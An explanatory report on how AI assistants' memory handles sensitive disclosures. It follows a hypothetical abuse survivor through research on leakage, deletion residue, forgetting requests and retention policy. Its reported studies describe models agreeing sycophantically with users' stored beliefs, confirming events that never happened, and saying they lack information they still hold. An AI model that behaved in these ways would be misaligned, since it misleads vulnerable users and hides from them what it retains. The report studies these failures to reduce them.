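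The failures seem to have happened because the memory systems fetched notes even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the question, after allowing for length. Better recall didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that scored highest on a separate recall test (78, against 49 for simple retrieval) was worse than simple retrieval at leaving details of the user's life out of answers.

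### Agreeing with what it remembers

Models did even worse when the notes recorded what the user believed. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote another 200 cases in which the user asks a neutral question and the memory contains a related opinion of theirs or a view they hold of themselves. The model should answer from the facts, and it fails if it leans improperly towards the user's view, which researchers call sycophancy. When models answered three times per case and one sycophantic answer counted as a failure, the median model failed 98% of cases and GPT-5.2, again the best, failed 59%. With one answer per case, the median model failed 87%.

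Models often agree with users even without memory, so memory isn't the only cause of these failures. Without the notes, five of the models still failed about 30% of the cases on average. Some of those failures may have been coincidences, since the judge could still see the notes and might have marked a model down for happening to share the user's opinion.

The cases dealt with beliefs about work, politics, identity, culture, health and money. Abuse was not among the categories, but the same habit could harm Ruth. Suppose her memory summary records that she thinks she provoked her former partner. A counsellor would remember that remark in order to question it. But if Ruth later asks why some people become violent at home, an assistant that leans towards her stored view could tell her, in effect, that she was right.

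Hu and colleagues found that memory could also make models more likely to confirm things that had never happened. They asked models about plausible but false events from the user's past and scored whether the models rejected them. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 even without memory, so its score had less room to fall. If Ruth is drafting a witness statement and misremembers telling the assistant that the police came, the assistant may not correct her.

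### What the fixes cost

One remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only notes that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero and improper agreement from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the questions that did need a memory, up from 20%. Having another model choose the notes cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 19% to 27%, but hardly changed how often models agreed with the user.

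In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same notes, either as one long list or sorted under headings such as health, housing and finance. When the sorting software could add its own headings, leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, and the models became slightly better at using relevant memories. They still agreed improperly with users about 95% of the time.

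The headings helped least with memories that belonged under several of them. Ruth's disclosure is about housing, a relationship, her health and possibly a crime. Wherever the software files the note, it will be missing from a section where she needs it or appear near a question that doesn't require it.

Instructions can help, but blunt ones also suppress useful memories. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it left out necessary facts along with private ones. Pulipaka and colleagues saw much the same when they told models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. They got a better balance with instructions, refined by an automated search, to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as established fact.

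None of these fixes made memory both safe and useful. The strict ones require users to repeat their disclosures, and most of the misuse continues under the mild ones.

### Advice after a crisis

A test that scores each answer on its own would miss answers that are relevant and kind but come at the wrong time. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant one night in March that she can't see the point of going on. A suggestion of long-term therapy may be too much for her the next morning. By June she may want help finding a counsellor, but the assistant may offer her another breathing exercise instead.

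*Remembering Is Not Enough* tested an assistant in simulated conversations. The researchers took the chat histories of 22 people, who had each donated at least six months of conversations, and varied tone and knowledge of health to create 1,584 simulated users. One model played the user, and Google's Gemma 4 played an assistant with memory like that in commercial products.

Each simulation ran for 60 sessions. In two of the three versions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety after 30 sessions of ordinary conversation. In one of these the user never mentioned the crisis again, and in the other they returned to it between one and three times. The third version had no crisis. With three kinds of crisis and three versions for every simulated user, there were 14,256 simulations.

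Three mental health professionals helped the researchers define good timing. The table shows how they classified each kind of advice, depending on the user's state.

| User's state | Getting through the moment, such as going for a walk | Setting up support, such as booking counselling | Long-term change, such as a course of therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In immediate crisis | Aligned | Premature | Premature |
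| Calmer, but still hurting | Aligned | Premature | Premature |
| Open to next steps | Lagging | Aligned | Premature |
| Getting help and rebuilding a routine | Lagging | Aligned | Aligned |

Advice didn't count as premature if the user had asked for it or if it was urgent safety advice during the crisis. A user moved to the next state only after two messages showed signs of it, and went back to the first state after any new crisis.

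In chats about the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. Most advice was well timed in both (81% and 85%). In a broader count, which apparently includes messages sent during the immediate crisis, 21% of advice was premature when the user never returned to the subject and 15% when they did.

Among users who raised the crisis again, those who became overwhelmed and withdrew got premature advice from the assistant 18% of the time, compared with 10% for those recovering steadily. Anxious users more often had the opposite problem. When they didn't raise the crisis again, 42% of the advice they got once they were ready for next steps was still about getting through the moment.

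The assistant's omissions were a larger problem than its recommendations. Fewer than 2% of sessions contained something the professionals considered unproductive, such as playing down the risks of self-harm. But when the user didn't return to the crisis, support the professionals expected was missing from 59% of sessions after suicidal thoughts, 61% after self-harm and 83% after severe anxiety. When the user did return to it, the figures were 31%, 38% and 67%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan what to do next.

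Users may not want all of this missing support. The paper describes the sessions it counted in two ways, so some of these omissions may have occurred during the crisis and others in later chats about something else. An assistant that offers no support during the crisis has failed the user, but a user who asks for a recipe a week later may prefer that the assistant not mention it. The researchers warn against reading their results as a call for more intervention, because some people choose not to return to a painful subject.

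The study also can't show whether memory made the advice better or worse, because every version of the assistant had memory, including both set-ups compared in an appendix. The appendix comparison followed one invented user for 30 sessions, in which Gemma made 13 recommendations. Three followed from something in its memory, two contradicted something in it, and eight did neither. Thirteen recommendations are far too few to settle anything, but they raise the possibility that most of the advice in the main study had little to do with what the assistant remembered.

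All the results come from one assistant model, and another model labelled the user's readiness and the kind of advice given. When two people checked 90 of the advice labels, the agreement rate was 71%. No real person received the advice, so the study can't show how much harm a premature suggestion does. OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries, for comparison, measured whether answers were safe but not whether they suited the user's stage of recovery.

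### Whether to bring it up

Guo and colleagues started from users' complaints. They interviewed 14 people who used AI companions and drew their main findings from eight who discussed memory in detail. The interviewee whose companion brought up a low mood during karaoke was one of several whose companions remembered correctly but chose badly what to bring up. One asked for an iced drink and was reminded not to have anything cold. Another was acting out a life-or-death scene when the character broke off to soothe a fear of thunder it remembered. A third had opened a new conversation to get away from a personal problem, but the assistant brought it up again.

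They also disliked being forgotten. One was pleased when her AI companion asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried yet, because the question continued something they had been doing together. She did not want the companion to announce that it remembered.

Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into Reconsider, a set of instructions that a developer can add to a model's prompt. The model puts each memory through five checks in order, and usefulness can't make up for failing the check on permission. In November, Ruth asked for help with a post showing her new living room. The table applies the checks to the memory that she moved to get away from a violent former partner.

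| Check | What the model asks | Ruth's post |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, and does it still hold? | It is hers. The move is over, but nothing suggests that the danger is |
| Permission | May the assistant use it here? | She has never said |
| Added value | What would go wrong without it? | The picture might show her street |
| Timing | Why does it matter now? | She is about to publish the picture |
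| Scope | What does the memory actually support? | Hiding where she lives, but not assuming that she is frightened today |

The model then has four options: ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention the relevant part, or ask first. Because the memory could help but Ruth's permission is unclear, the model should ask first without revealing the memory. It could say, "Would you like me to check the picture for anything that shows where you live?" When she asks for party games, the memory doesn't help, so the model should ignore it.

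Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios and had five models answer each one with and without the Reconsider procedure. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of answers without knowing which answer used the procedure. GPT-6 Pro preferred the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 21.3%. Fable preferred the Reconsider answer in 50.8% and the ordinary one in 28%. They rated the remaining pairs as ties.

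In one scenario, a user who had worried for weeks about an exam wanted to celebrate after it went well. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought them up again. With Reconsider, the model mentioned only that the recent tension could ease and offered a meal, a film or a walk. But the procedure could make a model too cautious. One user wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake, and the notes listed two likely causes, a late project and a lease renewal. Grok did not guess and made the user explain, when it could have asked which of the two they meant.

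Guo and colleagues have serious doubts about their judges. When both judges had a preference, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time, while chance would give 50%. In a separate rating of the ordinary answers, each judge gave relatively higher scores to models from its own company. Both judges found a clear benefit from the procedure for DeepSeek and Gemini, but the benefit for GPT and Claude could have been due to chance. The researchers also based the scenarios on the same interviews that had shaped the procedure, which probably gave it an advantage.

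A further test suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with memory. Reconsider also contains general advice about conversation, so Guo and colleagues removed only the parts about memory and retested DeepSeek and Claude. The full version scored higher than the shortened one by 6 points in GPT-6 Pro's grading and 7.5 in Fable's. With so few scenarios, these differences are too small to be sure of. Nobody has asked companion users which answers they prefer.

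Even a model that follows the procedure perfectly has all the notes in its input while it decides. Guo and colleagues point out that their instructions aren't a barrier, and that a system that has to exclude a memory must remove it before the model starts to write. If Ruth needs to be certain that the violence won't come up while she plans her son's party, the software has to leave that note out of the model's input.

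## Tests of summarising and deleting

By next spring, Ruth may feel settled and no longer want the company to hold her account of the violence. The company could replace it with a summary or delete it. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested both methods, mostly with invented conversations and with memory software that developers build into their own assistants. The summaries dropped details that users needed and could still include facts that users wanted hidden, while deletion usually left some of the information behind.

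### How one message becomes many

Ruth's January message led to a reply and a letter that both mention the violence, and its contents may also have gone into a saved note and the memory summary. When she asked about poor sleep in June, the model could have used the summary to write another note saying that she has slept badly since leaving a violent partner, even though she hadn't mentioned him in that conversation. The search index holds an embedding of each of these texts, and the company's backups hold everything.

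*Forget the Lineage* measured how far such copies spread. The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as a door code and the name of a building manager, in ten long conversations and had a model write summaries and facts from each session. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into at least one memory. The researchers then deleted the original messages in the ordinary way and checked what someone could learn by obtaining all the files, for example through a theft or a court order. They recovered some information about 70 of the 71 secrets.

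In a run with a smaller model, all 35 secrets remained in unused parts of the database. The researchers could identify 26 from the search index, and 14 appeared word for word in the model's notes and summaries.

A company can encrypt each stored item with a separate key and destroy that key when the user deletes the item. Any remaining copies of a deleted message, including those in backups, then become unreadable. But the notes and summaries have their own keys and stay readable, so 67 of the 71 secrets were still exposed with the larger model.

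### Compressing before the next question

Anyone who shortens a record has to choose what to leave out before knowing what the user will ask. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one form of compression under this condition in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* As a model reads a conversation, it stores the results of its calculations on each piece of text so that it doesn't have to repeat them. This store, called the cache, grows with every message. On a phone, it could take up more space than the model itself within a month, so the software has to delete parts of it.

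The researchers wrote 100 conversations of 30 exchanges each about things like reminders, the weather and shopping. In each conversation, the user twice mentioned something important in passing, such as a rash from penicillin. The software cut the cache to a fifth of its size before the user asked a question that depended on the remark. The model recalled the fact 97% of the time with the full cache and 0% or 1% of the time with a compressed one, depending on the compression method.

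Two of the methods did much better, at 83% and 87%, when the software had access to the question before compressing. Earlier tests had usually allowed this, which made the methods look more reliable than they would be in a real assistant. Most of the methods keep whatever text the model is attending to, and a passing remark about penicillin gets little attention while the user is asking for a shopping list. The most successful method recalled 43% of the facts when it kept 40% of the cache and 80% when it kept 60%, but keeping 60% saved much less space.

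In 99% of its failures, the assistant asked the user to supply the missing fact. This is much safer than inventing an answer, but it means the user has to disclose the fact again. An allergy is easy to repeat, but if the lost fact were the reason Ruth keeps her address private, she would have to explain the violence again. If she were only asking for help with a photograph, she and the assistant might both fail to realise that anything was missing.

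Losing a fact from the cache doesn't reliably delete it either. When the software had access to the question, it retained up to 86% of the parts of the cache that held the fact, so Zhu and colleagues warn against treating this kind of forgetting as deletion.

The closest this experiment came to testing written summaries was a separate list of lasting facts, which the researchers had the same model write and then consult when answering the question. With the list, the model recalled the fact 51% of the time. The researchers used a single instruction and didn't try to improve it, so a commercial product could do better. But any such list depends on the model recognising that a remark will matter later. Investigators who interviewed children left a quarter of the relevant details out of their notes, even though they knew what the notes were for.

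### What a summary hides

Summaries can also make secrets harder to get out of an assistant. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues use "deployment-time memorization" to mean what an assistant's memory software stores about its users, rather than what the model learned in training. They planted random codes in 500 conversation histories and compared three forms of memory: the user's own words, a list of key facts, and one sentence per session.

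Personalization Recall measures useful recall as the share of questions about the user's past that the assistant answers correctly. The Adversarial Extraction Rate is the share of planted codes that the assistant repeats exactly when someone tries to extract them, either by asking directly or by trying to get round its safeguards. The Forgetting Residue Score measures deletion residue by repeating those attempts after a deletion. It is the worse of two results, one for what comes from the original messages and one for what comes from the summaries.

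In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Google's Gemma 3 12B and the second for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The last column comes from a smaller test with 50 histories.

| What the memory holds | Useful recall | Codes extracted | Codes left after deleting only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 57%, 59% | 73%, 70% | 0%, 0% |
| Key facts | 52%, 54% | 29%, 28% | 21%, 22% |
| One sentence per session | 50%, 52% | 27%, 2% | 19%, not tested |

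Reducing the conversations to key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered useful recall by roughly five percentage points. Shortening them further helped a lot with GPT-4o-mini but hardly at all with Gemma.

Summaries also made deleting the original message less effective. When the memory held only the user's own words, deleting that message removed the code completely. When it held a summary of key facts, about a fifth of the codes survived, almost exactly as many as when the researchers deleted nothing. The model had never put the other four-fifths in the summary. No codes survived when the researchers rewrote the summary from the cleaned conversation, removed the code from every copy, or blacked it out everywhere.

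However, a summary is more likely to drop a random code than a disclosure like Ruth's. On a stricter measure of recall, Gemma's score for details that it had to reproduce exactly fell from 40% with full messages to 32% with one-sentence summaries, while its score for facts that it could paraphrase barely changed. The fact that Ruth's former partner was violent is easy to paraphrase, so a summary of her January chat might keep it, though she wants to hide it, and lose the reference number of her transfer application, which she needs.

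A summary protects the user only if the company deletes the full chat. If it keeps both, as the companies behind the main assistants generally do, the summary is another record of the disclosure.

### Telling the assistant to forget

Many people would simply type "please forget what I told you about my ex". Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested 135 such requests on six memory systems and on models that received the whole conversation each time. They made two versions of each conversation, one with the request and one with small talk in its place. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the version without the request.

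No system fully honoured more than two of the 135 requests. To do so, a system had to withhold the fact under several kinds of questioning, still answer questions about unrelated facts, and be able to learn similar facts later. Even when the researchers just asked about the fact, the systems did what the user wanted only between 7% and 54% of the time.

Often the request had no effect on the stored memories. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it saved the request as one more message. Another wrote notes on each part of the conversation once and never changed them. The hardest requests included those to forget a whole subject, such as everything medical, or everything from a certain period. Ruth's request would be one of these.

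Some systems forgot too much. One lost facts nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. A model that had the whole conversation often said it didn't have the information when asked about unrelated facts. If Ruth's assistant did this, she might think it had deleted everything, even though it still had all her information.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* found that asking a model to remove facts could even make it better at recalling them. In one test, GPT-5 nano correctly answered 89% of the questions about certain facts before the user asked it to remove them, and 95% afterwards. This is probably because each request repeated the fact near the end of the conversation.

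### Tracking where each memory came from

The same study proposes a system called DeLLM, which records which earlier messages were given to the model for each reply. If the user deletes a message, DeLLM also removes every reply that drew on it, then every reply that drew on those, and so on.

The researcher compared this with simpler methods, using 100 invented users who each shared ten facts about themselves and later asked for one to be removed. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 nano. The two rows on similar wording come from a test with 20 of these users.

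| Method | Removed fact still answered | Other facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to remove it | 96% | 99.7% |
| Delete messages with fairly similar wording | 9% | 86% |
| Delete messages with even slightly similar wording | About as rarely as with DeLLM | 25.8% |
| Delete everything that drew on it (DeLLM) | 2.5% | 100% |
| Keep no memory at all | 1% | None to keep |

Deleting by similarity either misses copies or removes most of what the user wanted to keep. In Ruth's case, a narrow search would miss the note about her sleep, while a broad one might remove the instruction never to publish her address, which she still needs.

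DeLLM avoids most of this by showing the model only the five most relevant earlier messages, so each reply has few sources. This made its recall five to seven percentage points worse on one test than that of a model with the full conversation, but better on another. DeLLM also counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer see it, even if a copy remains on disk. That would keep the message out of Ruth's conversations, but a thief or a court could still get the copy.

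*Forget the Lineage* applies the same idea to storage. Its system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key to Ruth's January message would make every later note and summary that drew on it unreadable, including copies in old backups, without the company having to find them. In the test with 71 secrets, someone with all the files and the current keys recovered none.

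Deleting messages also makes many harmless memories unreadable. If a user deletes a random share $p$ of their messages, a memory that the model wrote from $f$ messages has a probability of about $(1-p)^f$ of staying readable. When $p$ is 1%, that probability is 96% for a memory based on four messages but only 16% for one based on 180. Deleting 1% of the messages made 73% of the memories unreadable when the model wrote from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time.

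The company can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. In a run with one of Meta's Llama models, deleting 1% of the messages lowered the score on questions about the rest from 28.5 to 16.1, and rewriting raised it to 26.9. The simplest way to make deletion practical is to write many small notes instead of a single description of the user that draws on everything. The running summaries that assistants have adopted are therefore among the hardest forms of memory to delete from cleanly.

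### Secrets that other messages give away

Even perfect tracking covers only text the software wrote. Suppose Ruth had also asked how to keep her name off the public electoral register, which doorbell cameras record at night, and how to move her son to another school in the middle of term. None of these messages draws on the January one or mentions violence, but together they suggest it.

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem by writing 456 secrets into long invented conversations, each lasting one to three months. One or more messages stated each secret outright, and about eight others hinted at it. A reader with only the hints had to combine them to infer the secret, and various combinations worked. In one case, the user's company had hired a firm that belonged to its finance chief's wife. A reader could work this out from a contract, a company filing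 and some remarks about a dinner.

The researchers tried three levels of deletion on five memory designs, each with four models. After each deletion, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret twice. The first time, the model used the assistant's own memory search. The second time, they gave it all the surviving material related to the secret.

| What the researchers deleted | Answered through the assistant's search | Answered from the surviving material |
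|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The messages that stated the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Those and the ten messages most like the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Those and ten that a model chose from the 20 most like it | 4–33% | 39–76% |

Testing deletion by asking the assistant what it knows can miss sensitive information that remains, as the difference between the last two columns shows. With one design, after the most careful clean-up, the assistant could answer only about one question in ten, but the surviving material still revealed more than 40% of the secrets.

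Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough for the average secret, and no secret needed more than five deletions. The clean-up deleted ten messages but often picked the wrong ones, because it searched for messages worded like the request. In the finance chief's case, the dinner remarks are worded nothing like a request to forget a contract. In the three more elaborate designs, about two-thirds of the deleted messages were unrelated to the secret.

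Searching more widely for candidates to delete helped more than deleting more of them. In one comparison, deleting ten of 20 candidates left 52% of secrets recoverable. Deleting all 20 left 51%, while deleting ten chosen from 60 left 40%.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary chats reveal people's secrets. Zhang and colleagues wrote every secret so that other messages would reveal it, and their second test gave the model the relevant messages, which a stranger would have to find among thousands. Ruth's former partner wouldn't need to search as hard, because he already knows about the violence and mainly wants to know where she lives. A few messages about a school, a bus route and a nearby park could be enough for him to work that out.

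### Keeping details on the user's device

A company can't leak or fail to delete something it never received. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the user's device looks for private details in a message before it is sent. The system replaces each detail with a label giving its type, such as "EMAIL_1", and keeps a list on the device of what each label stands for. The company's model works with the labels, and the device puts the real details back into the answer.

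The researchers tested this on three memory systems with two sets of questions. Replacing all the private details that the small model had found lowered the systems' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. On one system, accuracy was 68.6% without protection, 67.9% with labels that gave the type of detail, 63.9% with labels that didn't, and 26.8% with asterisks. An assistant can still plan a route to "ADDRESS_1", for example, if it knows that this is an address.

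The protection depends on the small model finding the details. Its best version had a recall score of 87% on conversations packed with private information and 95% on more ordinary ones. The score gives partial credit, for instance when the model finds a detail but labels it wrongly, so it isn't the share of details found. Some details evidently still get through. The researchers, who work for a memory software company and the phone maker Honor, didn't test whether an outsider could identify people from the labelled text.

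For Ruth, the system would probably hide her former partner's name and both addresses. But the company might still receive the rest of her story, and someone who knew her could recognise it, as with the anonymised chats in the newspapers' lawsuit. If the system hides a diagnosis behind a label, the label still shows that there is one.

This design makes one kind of deletion easier. If Ruth erased an entry from the list on her phone, and no other copy of the list existed, nobody could turn the company's label back into her address. She wouldn't have to find every note that contained the label. But the list also puts her most dangerous details in one place, on the device her former partner would be most likely to pick up.

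### What a provider could promise

No provider can honestly promise that its assistant will forget something completely. The assistant's own assurance is worth little, so providers must base any promise on the software that does the deleting.

If a provider has kept a record of the text the model was given when it wrote each reply, note and summary, it could promise to delete the messages a user selects and everything the model wrote that drew on them. For older memories without such a record, it would have to discard the whole summary and write a new one from the remaining chats. In today's products, users have to find much of this material themselves through the menus. The provider could also give a date by which backup copies will be deleted or unreadable, except for anything it must keep by law.

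Deleting a message doesn't guarantee that nobody will work out the secret from other chats. It also can't retrieve copies that left the system before the user asked for deletion, or undo training that has already happened. If the user told the assistant the same thing on another day, that other message will remain.

The provider must also limit what it promises about summaries. It can show Ruth the summary and let her correct it before deleting the original, but it can't guarantee that the summary contains what she will need for an appeal next year.

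After a deletion, an honest notice to Ruth might read: "We have deleted the message you selected, our replies to it and two notes we wrote from it. Backup copies will be gone by 3 May. Your other chats may still contain clues to what was in the message." The notice should identify the message by its date and leave out its subject, or the notice will become another copy of what she deleted.

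## What to keep, for how long, and who decides

Deleting a disclosure cleanly is hard, so it is better to decide early what the assistant should keep. That means comparing the trouble a record saves with the harm it could do, and the balance changes over time. Once Ruth has moved, her January account becomes less and less useful to her, but a thief or her former partner could still do as much damage with it.

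### A simple model

The model below illustrates this comparison with made-up numbers. Suppose that keeping a record saves Ruth retelling worth $b$ a month at first, and that this need fades at a rate $\lambda$. After $t$ months, the record saves her $b e^{-\lambda t}$ a month. Suppose also that each month there is a chance $h$ that the wrong person will get the record and do harm $L$, in the same units as $b$. The expected harm is then $hL$ a month, and the record is worth keeping as long as

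$$b e^{-\lambda t} > hL.$$

The two sides become equal after $t^*$ months, where

$$t^* = \frac{\ln\left(b/(hL)\right)}{\lambda}.$$

At that point Ruth should delete the record. If $b$ is no larger than $hL$ to begin with, the assistant should never store it.

Suppose the full account has $b = 20$ and $L = 2{,}000$. A summary saves slightly less retelling ($b = 16$) but would do much less harm if the wrong person saw it ($L = 400$). If Ruth's need halves every six months, $\lambda$ is about 0.116 per month.

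| Monthly chance of exposure | Keep the full account for | Keep a summary for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 26 months | 38 months |
| 0.25% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1% | Not at all | 12 months |

For an account that only Ruth can open, the chance might be 0.05% a month, or about 0.6% a year. For a tablet that visiting relatives pick up, it might be closer to 1% a month, or about 11% a year. Both monthly figures are guesses.

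Rough guesses can still be useful. If the need for a record halves every six months, doubling either the risk or the harm means the record should be kept for six months less. So if the true risk is twice what Ruth thinks, she will keep the record six months too long.

Ruth also has to choose between the full account and the summary. At a monthly chance of 0.05%, the full account initially saves her 4 a month more than the summary and adds 0.8 a month in expected harm. Its net advantage disappears after about 14 months, so her best plan is to replace it with the summary then, and delete the summary after 38 months. At 0.25%, the two are equally good on the first day, and the summary is better after that. On these numbers, a full account makes sense only where very few people can reach it.

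### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the harm that follows when the wrong person gets the record. But an assistant can hurt Ruth without any leak by mentioning the violence while she plans a party, and it can spoil a witness statement if it has summarised her account wrongly. Bad timing and errors both make the record less useful to her, and could make it worse for her than having no record. The model also leaves out harm to other people, such as Ruth's son, who could be in danger too if her former partner found the flat.

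The need for a stored disclosure rarely fades gradually. Ruth needs the full account until her request and any appeal are over, and hardly needs it after that, so an expiry tied to the end of the case would suit her better than a fixed number of months.

The assistant should store less to begin with, because copies of a deleted record can survive in backups and other chats, and some of the risk will remain whatever Ruth does later. This is a better response to deletion residue than following the formula. If deletion removes only half the risk, Ruth would keep the record six months longer under the formula, because deleting it achieves less.

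Multiplying $h$ by $L$ also treats a tiny chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a small, certain monthly loss. A woman whose former partner might kill her could reasonably refuse to take that chance for convenience. And the record has no value to someone who would rather explain herself every time.

### Six kinds of disclosure

One retention period can't suit all disclosures, because they differ too much in how long people need them and how much harm they could do. The table lists a suggested default for each kind, which the user could change.

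| Disclosure | What to keep | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting health fact, such as a penicillin allergy | The fact, if the user agrees | The user removes it, with an occasional check that it is still true |
| Past trauma | At most an instruction, such as "do not ask about my father" | The user removes it |
| A present danger | An instruction that protects the person, without names or addresses | The user confirms that the danger has passed |
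| A crisis that is now over | A short safety note, apart from ordinary memory | A few weeks after the last sign of danger |
| Another person's secret | Nothing | The task ends |
| A fact that could cause legal trouble | Nothing, unless the user asks | The task ends, or a date the user sets |

The need for a lasting health fact hardly fades, so the model determines whether to keep it but not for how long. Saving an allergy is easy to justify, because forgetting it is dangerous and few people would exploit it. Someone's HIV status may be just as useful to an assistant that answers questions about medicines, but they could lose a job or a relationship if it leaked. The same person might sensibly save their allergy but not their HIV status.

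People seldom need an assistant to store the details of a past trauma, even if they need it to behave as if it knew them. The women who wanted midwives to know about their abuse mainly wanted to be treated differently, and an instruction about how to treat someone can often achieve that. If someone wants to talk about the trauma again, the assistant can listen without a stored account of it.

When a disclosure concerns a present danger, the most important factor is that the need to remember it fades slowly. Suppose Ruth's instruction to keep her address private is worth only 5 a month, that this value halves every five years, and that someone reading the instruction would do harm of 20. Even with a 1% chance of exposure each month, it would be worth keeping for 23 years. The assistant should ask before deleting it, because deleting it too early is a much worse mistake than keeping it too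 long.

A person in crisis has a strong need for support, but that need may not last. In the simulations in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, the assistant often failed to follow up, which is a reason to remember a crisis for a while. Months later, a note about the crisis could lead an assistant to mistake a question about chest pain for a sign of despair. No study has found the right period, so "a few weeks" is a judgement. Someone who wants longer support should be able to ask for it.

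Another person's secret is different from the user's own because the person it could hurt can't see, correct or delete the record. If Ruth asks how to support her sister after an abortion, the assistant can answer and save nothing. Carers need an exception because they may ask about the same relative every day. An assistant could save that the relative "can't swallow tablets" without saving a name or diagnosis.

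For legally risky facts, such as immigration status or a past offence, the benefit of remembering and the harm from exposure can both be large. The person may need the fact for every form they fill in, but an official who found it could do them enormous damage, so the safer default is not to save it.

### A proposal from mental health software

In *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, published in JMIR AI, Jewell (2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme for AI mental health tools. Jewell argues that most such tools use memory to seem familiar and keep people engaged, while clinicians use it to notice whether someone is getting better or worse. A tool with Jewell's "therapeutically informed memory" would also track whether someone is getting better or worse, using four types of memory that age in different ways.

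| Type | What it holds | How it ages | What it might hold about Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events, with their dates | Older, less relevant events count for less | Asked for a transfer in January because of violence |
| Pattern | Recurring thoughts, feelings and behaviour | New evidence strengthens, weakens or retires a pattern | Sleeps badly when she worries about her address |
| Semantic | Stable background, such as family and work | The tool checks now and then that it is still true | Has a son and rents her home |
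| State-responsive | The person's condition right now | It ends with the session, unless there is a stated reason to keep it | Can't see the point of going on |

The types work together. In the paper's example, a woman who tends to withdraw under strain cares for an ill parent who has just gone into hospital. If she says she is tired, the tool draws on all of this and asks how she is coping. If she says she feels hopeless or intends to harm herself, her present state takes priority and the tool turns to crisis support. The change should be gradual, so that ordinary sadness doesn't set off an emergency response.

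A pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one kind of evidence supports it. What people report about themselves counts for more than what the tool infers. Users should be able to see, correct and delete memories, reset the patterns, learn why the tool brought something up, and consent to each type of memory separately.

Nobody has tested whether the scheme helps patients, as Jewell acknowledges. The paper illustrates it with Yuna, a mental health tool that people use through their workplaces. Three of the paper's authors work for Yuna, and the others work for a company that Yuna paid for scientific services. We can still check the scheme against Ruth's case and the existing research.

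Deleting the crisis record when the session ends would protect Ruth from a lasting label, but the tool would then have no record of the March conversation when she asked about the strength of her sleeping tablets a week later. The scheme allows longer retention for a stated reason, and this would be a good one. A harder problem is that the paper's examples of episodic memory include "a moment of acute distress", so a tool could discard Ruth's state that night and save the same night as an event. The paper says developers shouldn't treat a retained state as an ordinary event, but gives no rule for telling them apart.

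Pattern memory is the riskiest part of the scheme outside a clinic. If Ruth often writes that she provoked her former partner, the scheme would record a pattern such as "blames herself". The models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested mostly went along with such beliefs. Patterns are also hard to delete cleanly because they draw on many conversations.

The scheme also does little to protect disclosures from leaks, courts or partners. The failures it lists are clinical, such as missing a sign of danger or bringing up a painful event. Giving an old event less weight doesn't delete it from storage, and when a user removes an event, the original transcript remains unchanged.

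A general assistant could still ask for separate consent for each type of memory and regularly check background facts. It should leave out pattern memory, because no clinician is there to notice when a pattern is wrong.

### The user and the provider

Ruth knows better than anyone how much she minds repeating herself and who might pick up her tablet. She could make a standing choice or decide item by item. A standing choice lets her decide once, calmly, but it may treat very different things alike. Anthropic gives Claude's users a single switch for sensitive topics. Someone who turns it on so that Claude remembers an allergy also lets it save her religion and politics, and has to delete those entries herself if she doesn't want them.

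Asking about each item is more precise, but people will click yes without reading if there are too many questions. The number depends on what triggers a question. Dash and colleagues found about 32 saved memories per person, and a question about each would be tiresome. Only about 2.3 per person contained special-category data, by GPT-4o's count. Even if adding violence, debt and similar subjects tripled that number, the average participant would have answered about seven questions in at least three months of regular use.

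Some people discuss an illness every day, which that average doesn't show. They would do better with a standing choice about that illness, so an assistant should offer standing choices by subject and ask only about sensitive things those choices don't cover.

The Canadian survivors' testimony suggests that most people will never choose a memory setting, so the provider decides for them by setting the default. That default should be to leave a sensitive disclosure in the chat and out of memory, because a user can tell the assistant again but can't take back what someone else has read.

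Providers can also refuse to save some information even when the user wants it saved. This makes sense when saving it would do serious harm to almost everyone and spare them little effort. Bank account numbers are a good example, because people can look them up. Anthropic bans saving both account numbers and immigration status, but the case for banning immigration status is weaker because some people need to mention it often. One argument for that ban is that few users can judge how likely officials are to demand their data. Even so, it would be fairer to let users save their immigration status after a clear warning and with an expiry date, but never to save it automatically.

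### Parents

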